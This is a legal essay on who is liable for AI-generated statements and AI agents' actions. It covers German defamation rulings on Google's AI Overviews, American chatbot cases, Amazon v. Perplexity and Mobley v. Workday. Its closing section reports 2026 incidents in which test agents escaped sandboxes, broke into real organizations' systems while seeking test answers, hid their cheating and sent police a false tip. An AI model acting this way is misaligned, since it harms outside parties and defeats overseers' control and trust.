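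A company whose website chatbot answers questions about its own business has a weak argument that the answers aren't its own. Google had a better argument, because its AI Overviews summarize other people's websites. In January 2026, when someone typed the name of Verlagshaus24, a German publisher's online shop, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, bills for phone calls that never happened and frequent name changes. The software had confused the publisher with unrelated companies.

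The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. Three weeks later, Google asked for more information. On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

German law distinguishes between someone who directly infringes another's rights and someone who only contributes to the infringement. Search engines have been in the second group since a 2018 decision of the Federal Court of Justice. They have to act only after someone notifies them of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The Munich judges put Google in the first group, on three grounds:

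- The overview answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, and added advice on what to do.
- It made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The page it cited first, a law firm's warning, didn't mention the publishers.
- The publishers couldn't sue the linked websites, which hadn't made the false statements. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, they might have no remedy against anyone.

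The judges added that the internet would be unusable without search engines but works well without AI summaries. They also thought Google could check an overview against its sources without contacting anyone.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that users could check, but held that a publisher is still liable for a false statement that readers could have disproved. They relied on older cases about people who read only a newspaper's front page. The overview made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges also noted that a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to verify it. The argument was even weaker against the publishers than it had been against Moffatt, because the publishers weren't the ones reading the overview and couldn't make their customers check it.

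The judges also had to weigh Google's right to free expression against the publishers' reputation. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that they gave Google's right less weight because the opinion in the overview came from an algorithm and didn't express anyone's conviction. The judges therefore treated the text as Google's own when deciding who was responsible for it, but gave it less protection than a journalist's opinion would have received. This position is defensible, since a company can be responsible for a product without believing anything.

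The order is a preliminary injunction, so it isn't final even in this case. Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*), and no appeals court appears to have ruled by early December.

Another German court has already followed the decision. Google's AI Mode, which answers searches with longer texts, attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. The doctor complained twice, and Google refused to act. On September 24, 2026, the Aachen Regional Court prohibited the statements. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) quotes the judges' remark that Google could have put the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have found that the statements were false. The remark credits the AI with more reliability than the case suggests, but Google would have had difficulty arguing that its own product was unreliable.

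Courts don't always treat an AI summary as the statement of the company that produced it. On June 1, four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court heard a perfume company's objection to overviews that recommended cheap imitations of its scents. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that each statement had a link to a matching search result. The judges held that users would see the text as a search result and not as Google's advertising, so Google hadn't used the company's trademarks. The two courts applied different laws to different facts. The Berlin overviews largely repeated their sources, while the Munich overview contained a made-up connection.

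Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every summary as the company's own would lead the company to suppress too much. Schneier supports the Munich ruling because a company that hires human writers is liable for their mistakes, and he thinks rewarding a company for replacing them would be perverse. He estimates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, but this assumes that every search produces a summary. The Munich rule is more convincing for invented claims than for faithful summaries of a mistaken source, where the victim can sue the source.

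### A reader who didn't believe it

Section 230, a 1996 statute, generally protects American website owners from liability for what other people post. It covers only information that somebody else provided, so it raises much the same issue as the Munich case. However, American courts have so far decided chatbot cases on other grounds.

In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI in Walters v. OpenAI, apparently the first American defamation case over a chatbot to reach judgment. Two years earlier Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun website, had asked ChatGPT about a gun-rights group's lawsuit. When he pasted in passages from the complaint, it summarized them correctly. When he gave it only a link, it first replied that it couldn't open links, then produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, had embezzled the group's money.

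OpenAI argued that Riehl knew better than to believe ChatGPT's summary, and the defense succeeded partly because he had checked it. He had a copy of the complaint, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and established within about an hour and a half that the story was false. He never published it. OpenAI also warned about errors in its terms and on the ChatGPT screen. Judge Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, and a statement that nobody reasonably takes as fact isn't defamatory.

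The warnings therefore counted for more than they had in Munich. But Riehl could compare the answer with the court file, which someone looking up a shop before ordering a magazine cannot do. If he had believed and printed the summary, OpenAI would have had a much weaker argument that nobody could take it seriously.

Judge Cason also ruled for OpenAI on two other grounds, either of which would have been enough. Walters had suffered no loss, and he hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, which American law requires even when a statement is false and damaging. A private person must prove at least negligence, but a public figure, as the judge found Walters to be, must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Walters argued in effect that it was careless to release a system that was known to make mistakes. The judge answered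 that this would amount to strict liability, and that OpenAI had worked harder than most to reduce errors.

The German publishers didn't have to prove fault, because they wanted an order to stop the statements rather than money. That difference explains the contrast as much as the judges' views of AI do. An American who wants damages has to look for a person at the company who knew something, much as B2C2's opponent had to show what B2C2's programmer knew. A specific complaint that the company ignored is better evidence than a general awareness that chatbots invent things, which is unlikely to be enough.

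Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges in a lawsuit that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist, and that Google didn't fix the problem after he reported it. Google's spokesman said the company discloses the risk of such errors, and that a creative enough user can get a chatbot to say something misleading. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026). She applied ordinary defamation precedents and left the new issues about AI for later.

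One of Starbuck's theories, based on what the chatbot told him, is that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model. Judge Adams called the theory sensational but wouldn't rule out, before seeing any evidence, that an AI system can review its own programming. Starbuck will need better evidence at trial, because his complaint that the chatbot makes things up about him also gives a jury reason to doubt its account of its own design.

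### A product or speech

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 at age 14. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters imitate fictional people, and had become closely attached to one of them. Garcia sued Character Technologies, which developed the app, along with its founders and Google. She complained about the app's design, including its failure to check users' ages. The app displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up, but this didn't address her complaint, which didn't depend on her son having believed a false fact.

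In Garcia v. Character Technologies, the company's main defense was that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the chatbot's words as speech. Courts have often dismissed similar lawsuits over songs, films and games. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she wasn't prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants hadn't explained why words that a language model strings together should qualify.

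She also let the product liability claims proceed, treating the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about defects in its design but not for her complaints about the ideas expressed in the conversations. This distinction is workable for a missing age check, but it is much harder to apply to a character's tendency to keep a lonely teenager talking, which involves both a design decision and what the character says.

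The Hangzhou judges, by contrast, classified their chatbot as a service, to which China's strict product liability doesn't apply. They reasoned that it had no fixed purpose and no practical quality standard, that its provider couldn't foresee or control every answer, and that strict liability would hold back the industry. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI“Hallucinations”* (2026) explains that they expected more from companies offering medical advice, counseling or emotional companionship. An app like Character.AI would fall into that group and would probably need more than a general warning about inaccurate answers.

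Garcia's case leaves the question open in American law. Judge Conway ruled only on whether the lawsuit could continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had heard evidence about the design.

### Who copied the song?

In copyright cases, companies argue that the user made the answer, which goes further than saying that the user should have checked it. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced much of the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that the user makes the copy, since the output exists only because of the user's prompt.

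The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2025), which later ruled against Google, rejected this in November 2025. It held that the operator of a language model is responsible for infringing output because the operator controls the act. OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the model that memorized the lyrics, while the users had contributed a short question. But the judges accepted that control can pass to a user who provokes the output. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court.

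A user who types "give me the words to this song" decides only which song they want, which is too little to make them responsible for the chatbot's answer. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks a prompt is usually too little to make the user an author, for much the same reason.

Chinese courts considered a more even division of labor between a platform and its users in litigation over Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. Users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman to an image-generation platform and trained models there that produced lookalikes. According to the lawyer Liang, the courts held the platform liable for helping users infringe, not for doing the copying itself. The platform had profited without adopting reasonable controls.

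The Munich court's exception for provoked output could also matter in defamation. Google's remark about creative users would be a serious defense if Starbuck had needed elaborate prompts to produce the accusations against him, or if nobody else had ever seen them. It would not help Google against Verlagshaus24, because Google's own search box had suggested the word "scam".

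## Who acts when an AI agent acts on a user's instructions?

In *Amazon v. Perplexity* (August 2026), an American appeals court concluded that a shopper using an AI agent, not the company behind the agent, had entered the store's website. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), no federal appeals court had previously ruled on how federal law applies to such tools. A Munich court took a different approach when ChatGPT users asked for song lyrics. It treated the replies as OpenAI's act because the users had contributed only a short question, though a shopper who tells an AI agent to buy toothpaste contributes little more.

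### How Comet shops

Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, as Google Chrome does, and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* describes how a request to find something on Amazon travels:

1. The user types the request into Comet.
2. The browser asks Amazon's servers for a page and displays it, as any browser would.
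3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on how to move around the store.
5. The Assistant follows the instructions in the browser, Amazon sends the next page, and the cycle repeats.

Perplexity's servers work out what to do, but on this description they never contact Amazon's servers. Only the user's browser does that.

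Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release, and again afterwards, that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if Comet had disclosed it in the "user-agent string", a line of text that a browser sends to identify itself, but Perplexity chose not to do that. In a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity claimed broad rights to collect shoppers' passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. It also complained that the Assistant didn't offer shoppers the option of adding a product to a delivery already on its way. *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* (Yona, 2026) reports that Perplexity said Amazon objected because it would lose the audience for its advertising.

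### Two permissions

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress first passed in 1984 to deal with hackers. The Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. A company can also sue if a violation costs it at least $5,000 in a year. Amazon added a claim under a similar California statute. In its complaint, quoted in JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking*, Amazon called Perplexity an intruder and said it made no difference that the trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick".

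On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, though she had said at the hearing that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Amazon's staff had also spent many hours building tools to detect and block Perplexity's Comet, and this work cost far more than $5,000. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that because Amazon had refused access, it didn't matter whether its customers had agreed.

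She relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. It promised rewards to users who recruited others, and with their consent it caused messages promoting Power to go out to their Facebook friends. Facebook told Power to stop, but Power continued. The court held that Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their own pages, and from Facebook, which stored the pages on its servers. The judges compared this to a person who borrows the key to a friend's safe-deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can ban that person even if the friend agreed to the visit.

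The analogy suits Amazon if Perplexity is the visitor. On appeal, Perplexity argued in effect that it had never been to the bank.

### "A tool, not a person"

Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number without anyone thinking that Apple has entered the store. If the Assistant had any intent, Perplexity said, it was the user's. Amazon answered that Safari doesn't navigate a store by itself. Perplexity had described the Assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper", and Perplexity's servers directed where it went.

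Judge Milan Smith, writing for all three judges, began with the text of the Act, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. For the meaning of "whoever", he cited a definition from the firearms part of the criminal code. It covers individuals, companies and several other kinds of organization, but not software, so he called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The definition covers both the shopper and Perplexity, so it can't be used to choose between them.

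The judges decided who had accessed Amazon's computers by looking at the path the data took. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or part of one, so the judges had to determine whether Perplexity had used its tool, the Assistant, to enter Amazon's computers. They took their account of the technology from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group and several allies filed in support of Perplexity. Because Perplexity's servers communicated only with the user's computer, the judges concluded that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not "by themselves" amount to entry, and that the user had entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help.

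The panel still had to address Power Ventures. Judge Smith pointed out that the court in 2016 had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook's computers, and had focused on authorization. This distinction is thin, as he partly acknowledged, because the earlier opinion implied throughout that Power was the one gaining entry. He also didn't think Meta v. BrandTotal, the 2022 trial-court decision Perplexity relied on most, fit the case. There, a browser extension passively recorded data that Facebook sent to its users, while the Assistant actively moves around the store.

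Finally, the judges applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The rule applied even though Amazon's lawsuit was civil, because the Act's words must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, shoppers who sent the Assistant there might be its accomplices, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to make them criminals. This argument is stronger than the one about "whoever", because it gives a reason to read the Act narrowly even to someone who thinks that Perplexity did, in an ordinary sense, go into the store.

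Amazon also failed to persuade the judges that it needed an injunction before trial. Its evidence that shoppers might get a worse price or delivery option was weak. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. Judge Smith thought a ban would "impair consumer choice".

He was careful to list what the court had not decided:

- **Control:** on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in such a way that Perplexity itself gains entry.
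- **Other claims:** Perplexity might still be liable for what the Assistant does in other contexts, including tort claims, which are civil claims for wrongs such as negligence or interference with property.
- **Terms of service:** Amazon can still regulate its own customers' access by contract.
- **Later technology:** the ruling covers the Assistant only as the two sides' filings described it.

### After the ruling

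The injunction took effect only briefly, if at all. Judge Chesney paused it for a week, and in mid-March a two-judge panel of the appeals court suspended it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026). At the June hearing, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding it, Riley reports in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (2026).

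On August 18, two weeks after losing, Amazon asked a larger group of the court's judges to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

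Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that server evidence contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If Amazon can prove that the real data path differed from the one in the record, the August ruling may not protect Perplexity, because the judges limited it to that record. The court appears not to have ruled on the new complaint by early December.

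Amazon started blocking Muse, an AI agent from Meta, saying that it didn't identify itself while browsing and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent couldn't see passwords. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon got a message that an unauthorized AI agent was violating conditions that customers had agreed to, so Amazon is already reminding customers that they have obligations of their own.

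### Does it matter where the software runs?

Suppose Ana, the café owner, can order the same forty boxes of cups through either of two AI agents. One runs in the browser on her laptop. The other runs on its provider's computers and signs in to the wholesaler's website from there with her password. Her instructions and the purchase are the same either way. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Ana enters the website in the first case. In the second, the provider may be the one that enters, because its computer communicates directly with the wholesaler's.

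*Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026), a commentary by a finance lawyer, argues that where the software runs can't be a lasting test, because companies increasingly run AI agents on their own servers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, already works on its own virtual computer. The EFF replies that the ruling was right both technically and legally. The reply has some force, because a statute about entering computers can hardly ignore whose machine communicated with whose. But the judges left open the question of Perplexity's "control" over the Assistant, which is broader than where it runs, so a later court could give less weight to which computers exchanged data.

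Wu would instead look at whom the AI agent was acting for. A provider would start with the same right of access as its user, and would lose it only if it used that access for its own purposes. Wu relies on a 2018 Ninth Circuit decision about Rimini Street, a company that supported Oracle's software for Oracle's customers. Rimini downloaded Oracle's materials with automated tools, which Oracle's terms prohibited. The court held that this didn't violate California's computer-access statute, because the customers were entitled to the materials and Rimini had only collected them by a forbidden method. Wu sees the disguised Assistant similarly, because the shopper's password was still valid and Amazon was objecting to the shopper's choice of software.

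This test also explains *Power Ventures* better than Judge Smith's opinion does. Power's messages recruited people to its website, so Power was acting on its own behalf even if its users had agreed to help.

The test is harder to apply when an AI agent acts for both the user and its provider. A shopping service might buy the cups Ana asked for while keeping the wholesaler's price list to train its next model, or favor brands that pay it a commission. Wu accepts that a website owner can't see what the user asked for, but answers that the owner can examine the requests that reach its servers and get the provider's records during a lawsuit. That may be realistic for Amazon, but a cup wholesaler is unlikely to spend the money to find out.

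### The shopper's risk

If a court rules that the user accessed the site, the user may become the person to sue. In comments on a post by McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's customers, under the computer-access statutes or other theories. The court's footnote about terms of service at least invites contract claims. Few shoppers have read those terms, and Goldman worries that people could have to check each website's rules before using ordinary software on it.

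The risk of a hacking claim against an ordinary shopper looks small in the Ninth Circuit. The judges read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly, partly to protect shoppers. In Van Buren, the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant did not violate the Act when he searched a database he was entitled to use, even though his department prohibited his purpose. Retailers also have little reason to sue their customers. For most shoppers, losing an account is a more realistic risk than a lawsuit. Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of customers who use forbidden AI agents, but Wu found no sign in the court record that it had done so to any Comet user.

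Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, says that retailers and publishers now face traffic from AI agents that no statute lets them bar. This claim is broader than the ruling, which considered two statutes and one product at a preliminary stage. Website owners can still block AI agents by technical means, as Amazon did with Muse. But blocking works poorly against software that doesn't identify itself, and the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Perplexity had deliberately disguised the Assistant after Amazon first blocked it.

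Wu answers that Amazon also sends AI agents to other people's websites. Its "Buy for Me" feature buys products from other retailers for Amazon's customers. If a website's objection were enough to make an AI agent's visit a federal offense, any of those retailers could use the same rule against Amazon.

Goldman also mentions an older case that might help Amazon. In 2007 Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy seats before the public could. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG passed their requests through many internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. He thinks a software company may become the legally relevant actor if it crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line" in helping its users. That would reconcile the cases, but a company designing an AI agent can't tell in advance where the line is.

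### Who pressed the button?

Copyright lawyers argued over this question long before AI agents existed. Cablevision, a cable company, planned to let its customers record television programs without a recorder at home. A customer would choose a program with the remote control, and Cablevision's computers would make and store a separate copy for that customer. Film studios and television networks sued, saying that Cablevision itself was copying their programs.

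In Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings (2008), the federal appeals court in New York held that customers who recorded shows on Cablevision's remote video recorder made the copies themselves. The court reasoned that with an ordinary video recorder, the person who presses the button makes the recording, not the manufacturer. The judges didn't think it mattered that Cablevision owned the machine and kept it in its own building. They compared Cablevision to a shop that lets customers use its photocopier.

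Under this reasoning, Ana would be the one acting whether her AI agent ran on her laptop or on a remote server, which avoids the oddity in the Ninth Circuit's test. But the New York judges distinguished commanding a system that automatically obeys from asking a human employee to make the copy. Cablevision's customers chose the exact program and left no choices to the machine. Someone who asks an AI agent for "a good present for my nephew" leaves it to choose the present, the seller and the price. That request is more like one to an employee, although a court couldn't attribute the choice to the AI agent, because it isn't a person.

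Courts don't always treat the person who presses the button as the one who acts, even when the machine is simple. Aereo let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet, each through a tiny antenna assigned when they picked a program. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that Aereo was performing the programs, chiefly because its business was so similar to the cable systems that Congress had meant the Copyright Act to cover. The dissenting justices would have held the subscribers responsible because they chose the programs.

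A court can decide that the user did the copying and still hold a company responsible for assisting, which is roughly how the Chinese courts treated the platform in the Ultraman litigation. The Cablevision case did not settle whether Cablevision was liable for helping its customers infringe, because the companies suing it had agreed not to argue that.

### Agents in law and "electronic agents"

If Ana sent a human buyer to the wholesaler, agency law would bind her to purchases she had authorized and to purchases the wholesaler reasonably believed she had authorized because of something she had said or done. For any other purchase, Ana would owe nothing, but the buyer might have to compensate the wholesaler for claiming authority that didn't exist.

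An AI agent can't take the buyer's place in these rules, because the Restatement treats a program as its user's instrument. If the program malfunctions, the legal consequences for the user are the same as if any other instrument had malfunctioned. The wholesaler therefore has one fewer possible defendant and can pursue only Ana and the companies behind the software.

The Restatement's rule is less helpful when several people could plausibly be the user. Ana uses the AI agent to buy cups, and the purchasing company uses it to serve customers. In Amazon v. Perplexity, both sides could agree that the Assistant was an instrument and still disagree about whose instrument it was.

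Legislation partly answers this question for contracts. Besides the federal provision on electronic agents, every American state except New York, which has its own statute, has adopted some version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under the model law, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed the terms. The drafters described an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results.

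The model law attributes an electronic order to a person if it was "the act of the person". The seller can prove this with any evidence, such as a login or a security code. It would normally be enough for the wholesaler to show that the order for porcelain cups came through Ana's account after she had asked for cups.

One provision lets a human cancel an order made by mistake while dealing with the other side's electronic agent, if the software gave no chance to correct the error and the person acts promptly. It would help Ana if she had typed 400 boxes instead of 40 into the wholesaler's automated order form. But it fits her actual problem badly, because she asked for the right cups and the software acting for her made the mistake.

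The drafters had in mind traditional programs, which act only within limits a programmer has set. They foresaw that AI might produce software able to learn and devise its own instructions, and left judges to adapt the definition. The case about ten bitcoins for one ether shows how hard that may be when a rule depends on what somebody knew. But a court deciding only whether a contract exists can usually do so without finding out why the software chose a particular cup.

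Under both contract law and computer-access law, the shopper is therefore the one who acted in Amazon's case. Amazon accepted the money from sales that Comet made, and it treated the shopper as the buyer but Perplexity as the intruder in the same purchase. The Ninth Circuit treated the shopper as both the buyer and the person who accessed Amazon's computers.

### When the vendor is the agent in law

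Software can't be an agent in law, but the company that supplies it can. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in California, refused to dismiss the main claims in Mobley v. Workday. Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some job candidates and rejected others. Workday replied that it only supplied tools and that its customers made the hiring decisions. American employment-discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents, and earlier courts had applied this to outside firms that took over an employer's traditional functions. If Mobley's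 allegation was true, the employers had delegated part of hiring to Workday. Judge Lin saw no reason to treat Workday differently because it used AI instead of a person reading résumés in an office, and she thought that doing so could gut the anti-discrimination laws.

The argument against Workday depends on how much of the decision its software made. She didn't suggest that every software company is legally its customers' agent. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by criteria the employer typed in doesn't take over any of the employer's judgment, and the same could be said of an email program that sends the rejections.

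Perplexity would be in a weaker position under that approach than it was in the Ninth Circuit, because its servers determine how to carry out the shopper's request. But the two courts applied different statutes. Judge Smith had to decide who had entered a computer under a criminal law that he had reason to read narrowly. Judge Lin was interpreting a definition that expressly includes anyone acting for the employer. The laws she was applying are meant to protect people who have no say in how an employer hires, and Mobley hadn't chosen Workday the way Comet's users had chosen Comet.

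The employment statutes also allow more than one party to be liable. If Workday is legally an agent, the employers that rejected Mobley can still be liable for discrimination, because delegating a decision doesn't release the person who delegated it. The Ninth Circuit treated the user and Perplexity as alternatives when it concluded that "the user (not Perplexity)" had accessed Amazon, although two parties can commit many wrongs together.

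Mobley still has to prove his case. Judge Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination, leaving claims that the software disadvantaged certain groups, whether or not anyone meant it to. In May 2025 she let the age-discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40 across the country. Workday had told the court that its software was used in rejecting about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. The case doesn't appear to have reached a verdict as of early December 2026.

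## Who answers when an agent does something nobody asked for?

Amazon and Perplexity disagreed about who had entered Amazon's store, but nobody doubted that a shopper had wanted to buy something. During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed cases in which their AI agents got into other organizations' computers without anyone asking them to. A judge in such a case will find engineers who gave the agent a task, but nobody who wanted it to get into those computers.

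### What the companies reported

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left the closed environment where it was testing their hacking skills and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the break-in took place over five days and that the models were apparently looking for answers to the test. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that some 700 took part. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Painter also said the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating.

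Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the tests, Claude was told to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text, and that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. Claude got into the systems of three real organizations, in one case reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

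In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In October Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders.

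Nobody appears to have been physically hurt in these incidents. The victims lost data, privacy and staff time, and American law protects people less well against these losses than against physical injury or property damage.

### Computer-crime law

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that if they replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the Hugging Face incident, the result "would read like a criminal indictment". But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access, and under US Justice Department policy, prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) notes that nobody at the AI companies directed or even suggested an attack on outsiders. Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity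 unit in the department's computer-crime section, told Johnson that he wouldn't look to a charge under the current Act.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity makes it easier for a prosecutor to argue that OpenAI "accessed" Hugging Face. If Perplexity's Assistant was a tool, OpenAI's agents were too, and OpenAI both developed and used them. The prosecutor would still have to show that someone at OpenAI intended the access.

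Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) analyzes three situations. To illustrate them, suppose Ana wants to know what other cafés pay the wholesaler for cups.

- She tells her AI agent to break into the wholesaler's records. Ana is a hacker who used software.
- She tells it to get the best price it can, whatever that takes, and it breaks in. The law firm thinks a court might ask how foreseeable this was, given her instruction and what she knew about the agent's abilities.
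- She tells it to compare published prices, and it breaks in anyway. Without earlier warnings, her intent would be very hard to prove.

Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge by showing willful blindness. The Supreme Court requires proof that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds is seeking out the facts rather than avoiding them.

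Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could plead ignorance, and that any repetition is "at a minimum knowing". His argument supports recklessness better than intent, because a company can know that a few of its thousands of agents may get out without knowing that one of them is entering a particular computer. Jenifer Hanki's battery claim against Waymo has the same weakness. The argument for intent is much stronger if the company discovers a break-in while it is happening and lets the agents continue.

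Alston & Bird knew of no criminal case over autonomous hacking at the end of July 2026, and prosecutors don't appear to have brought one since.

### Negligence

Someone who sues for negligence doesn't have to prove that anyone intended harm, and Anthropic's July report would help such a plaintiff. It lists precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking the internet connections beforehand, watching the logs during the tests, and reading the transcripts more thoroughly. Anthropic also wrote that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behavior. It had left them off to measure what the models could do without them. Uber had a similar reason for switching off Volvo's emergency braking in the car that killed Elaine Herzberg. Turning off safeguards for this reason is defensible only if other protections are in place.

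Anthropic writes in the report that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Engineers review failures this way, but a jury could still assign part of the fault to Irregular. American judges generally don't let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident to prove carelessness, because that would discourage repairs. Many do admit the defendant's own investigation of what went wrong, so a company takes a legal risk by publishing a frank one.

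The plaintiff must also show that the harm was foreseeable. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, but it withdrew that description some weeks later in a fuller assessment (Anthropic, 2026). It found that the models had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and it identified "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's earlier reports on its models had described milder forms of both, which helps a plaintiff, although Anthropic can respond that its testing before release had not revealed anything this serious.

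When Anthropic recreated one incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic cautions that simulation results may not carry over to real situations. Even so, a company that has such figures will have a harder time than earlier defendants claiming that a break-in surprised it.

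Even if carelessness is easy to prove, Hugging Face may not be able to recover what it spent investigating and securing its systems. In most American states, a person who carelessly causes a stranger purely financial loss, with no injury or property damage, usually doesn't have to pay for it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does let victims recover such costs, but only if the access was intentional, so proving carelessness wouldn't be enough.

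The other obstacle is that harm can happen even when everyone is careful. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. Suppose a well-run service completes ten million tasks a day and one task in a million harms an outsider. There would be ten victims a day, and none could point to anything the company should have done differently.

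### Product liability

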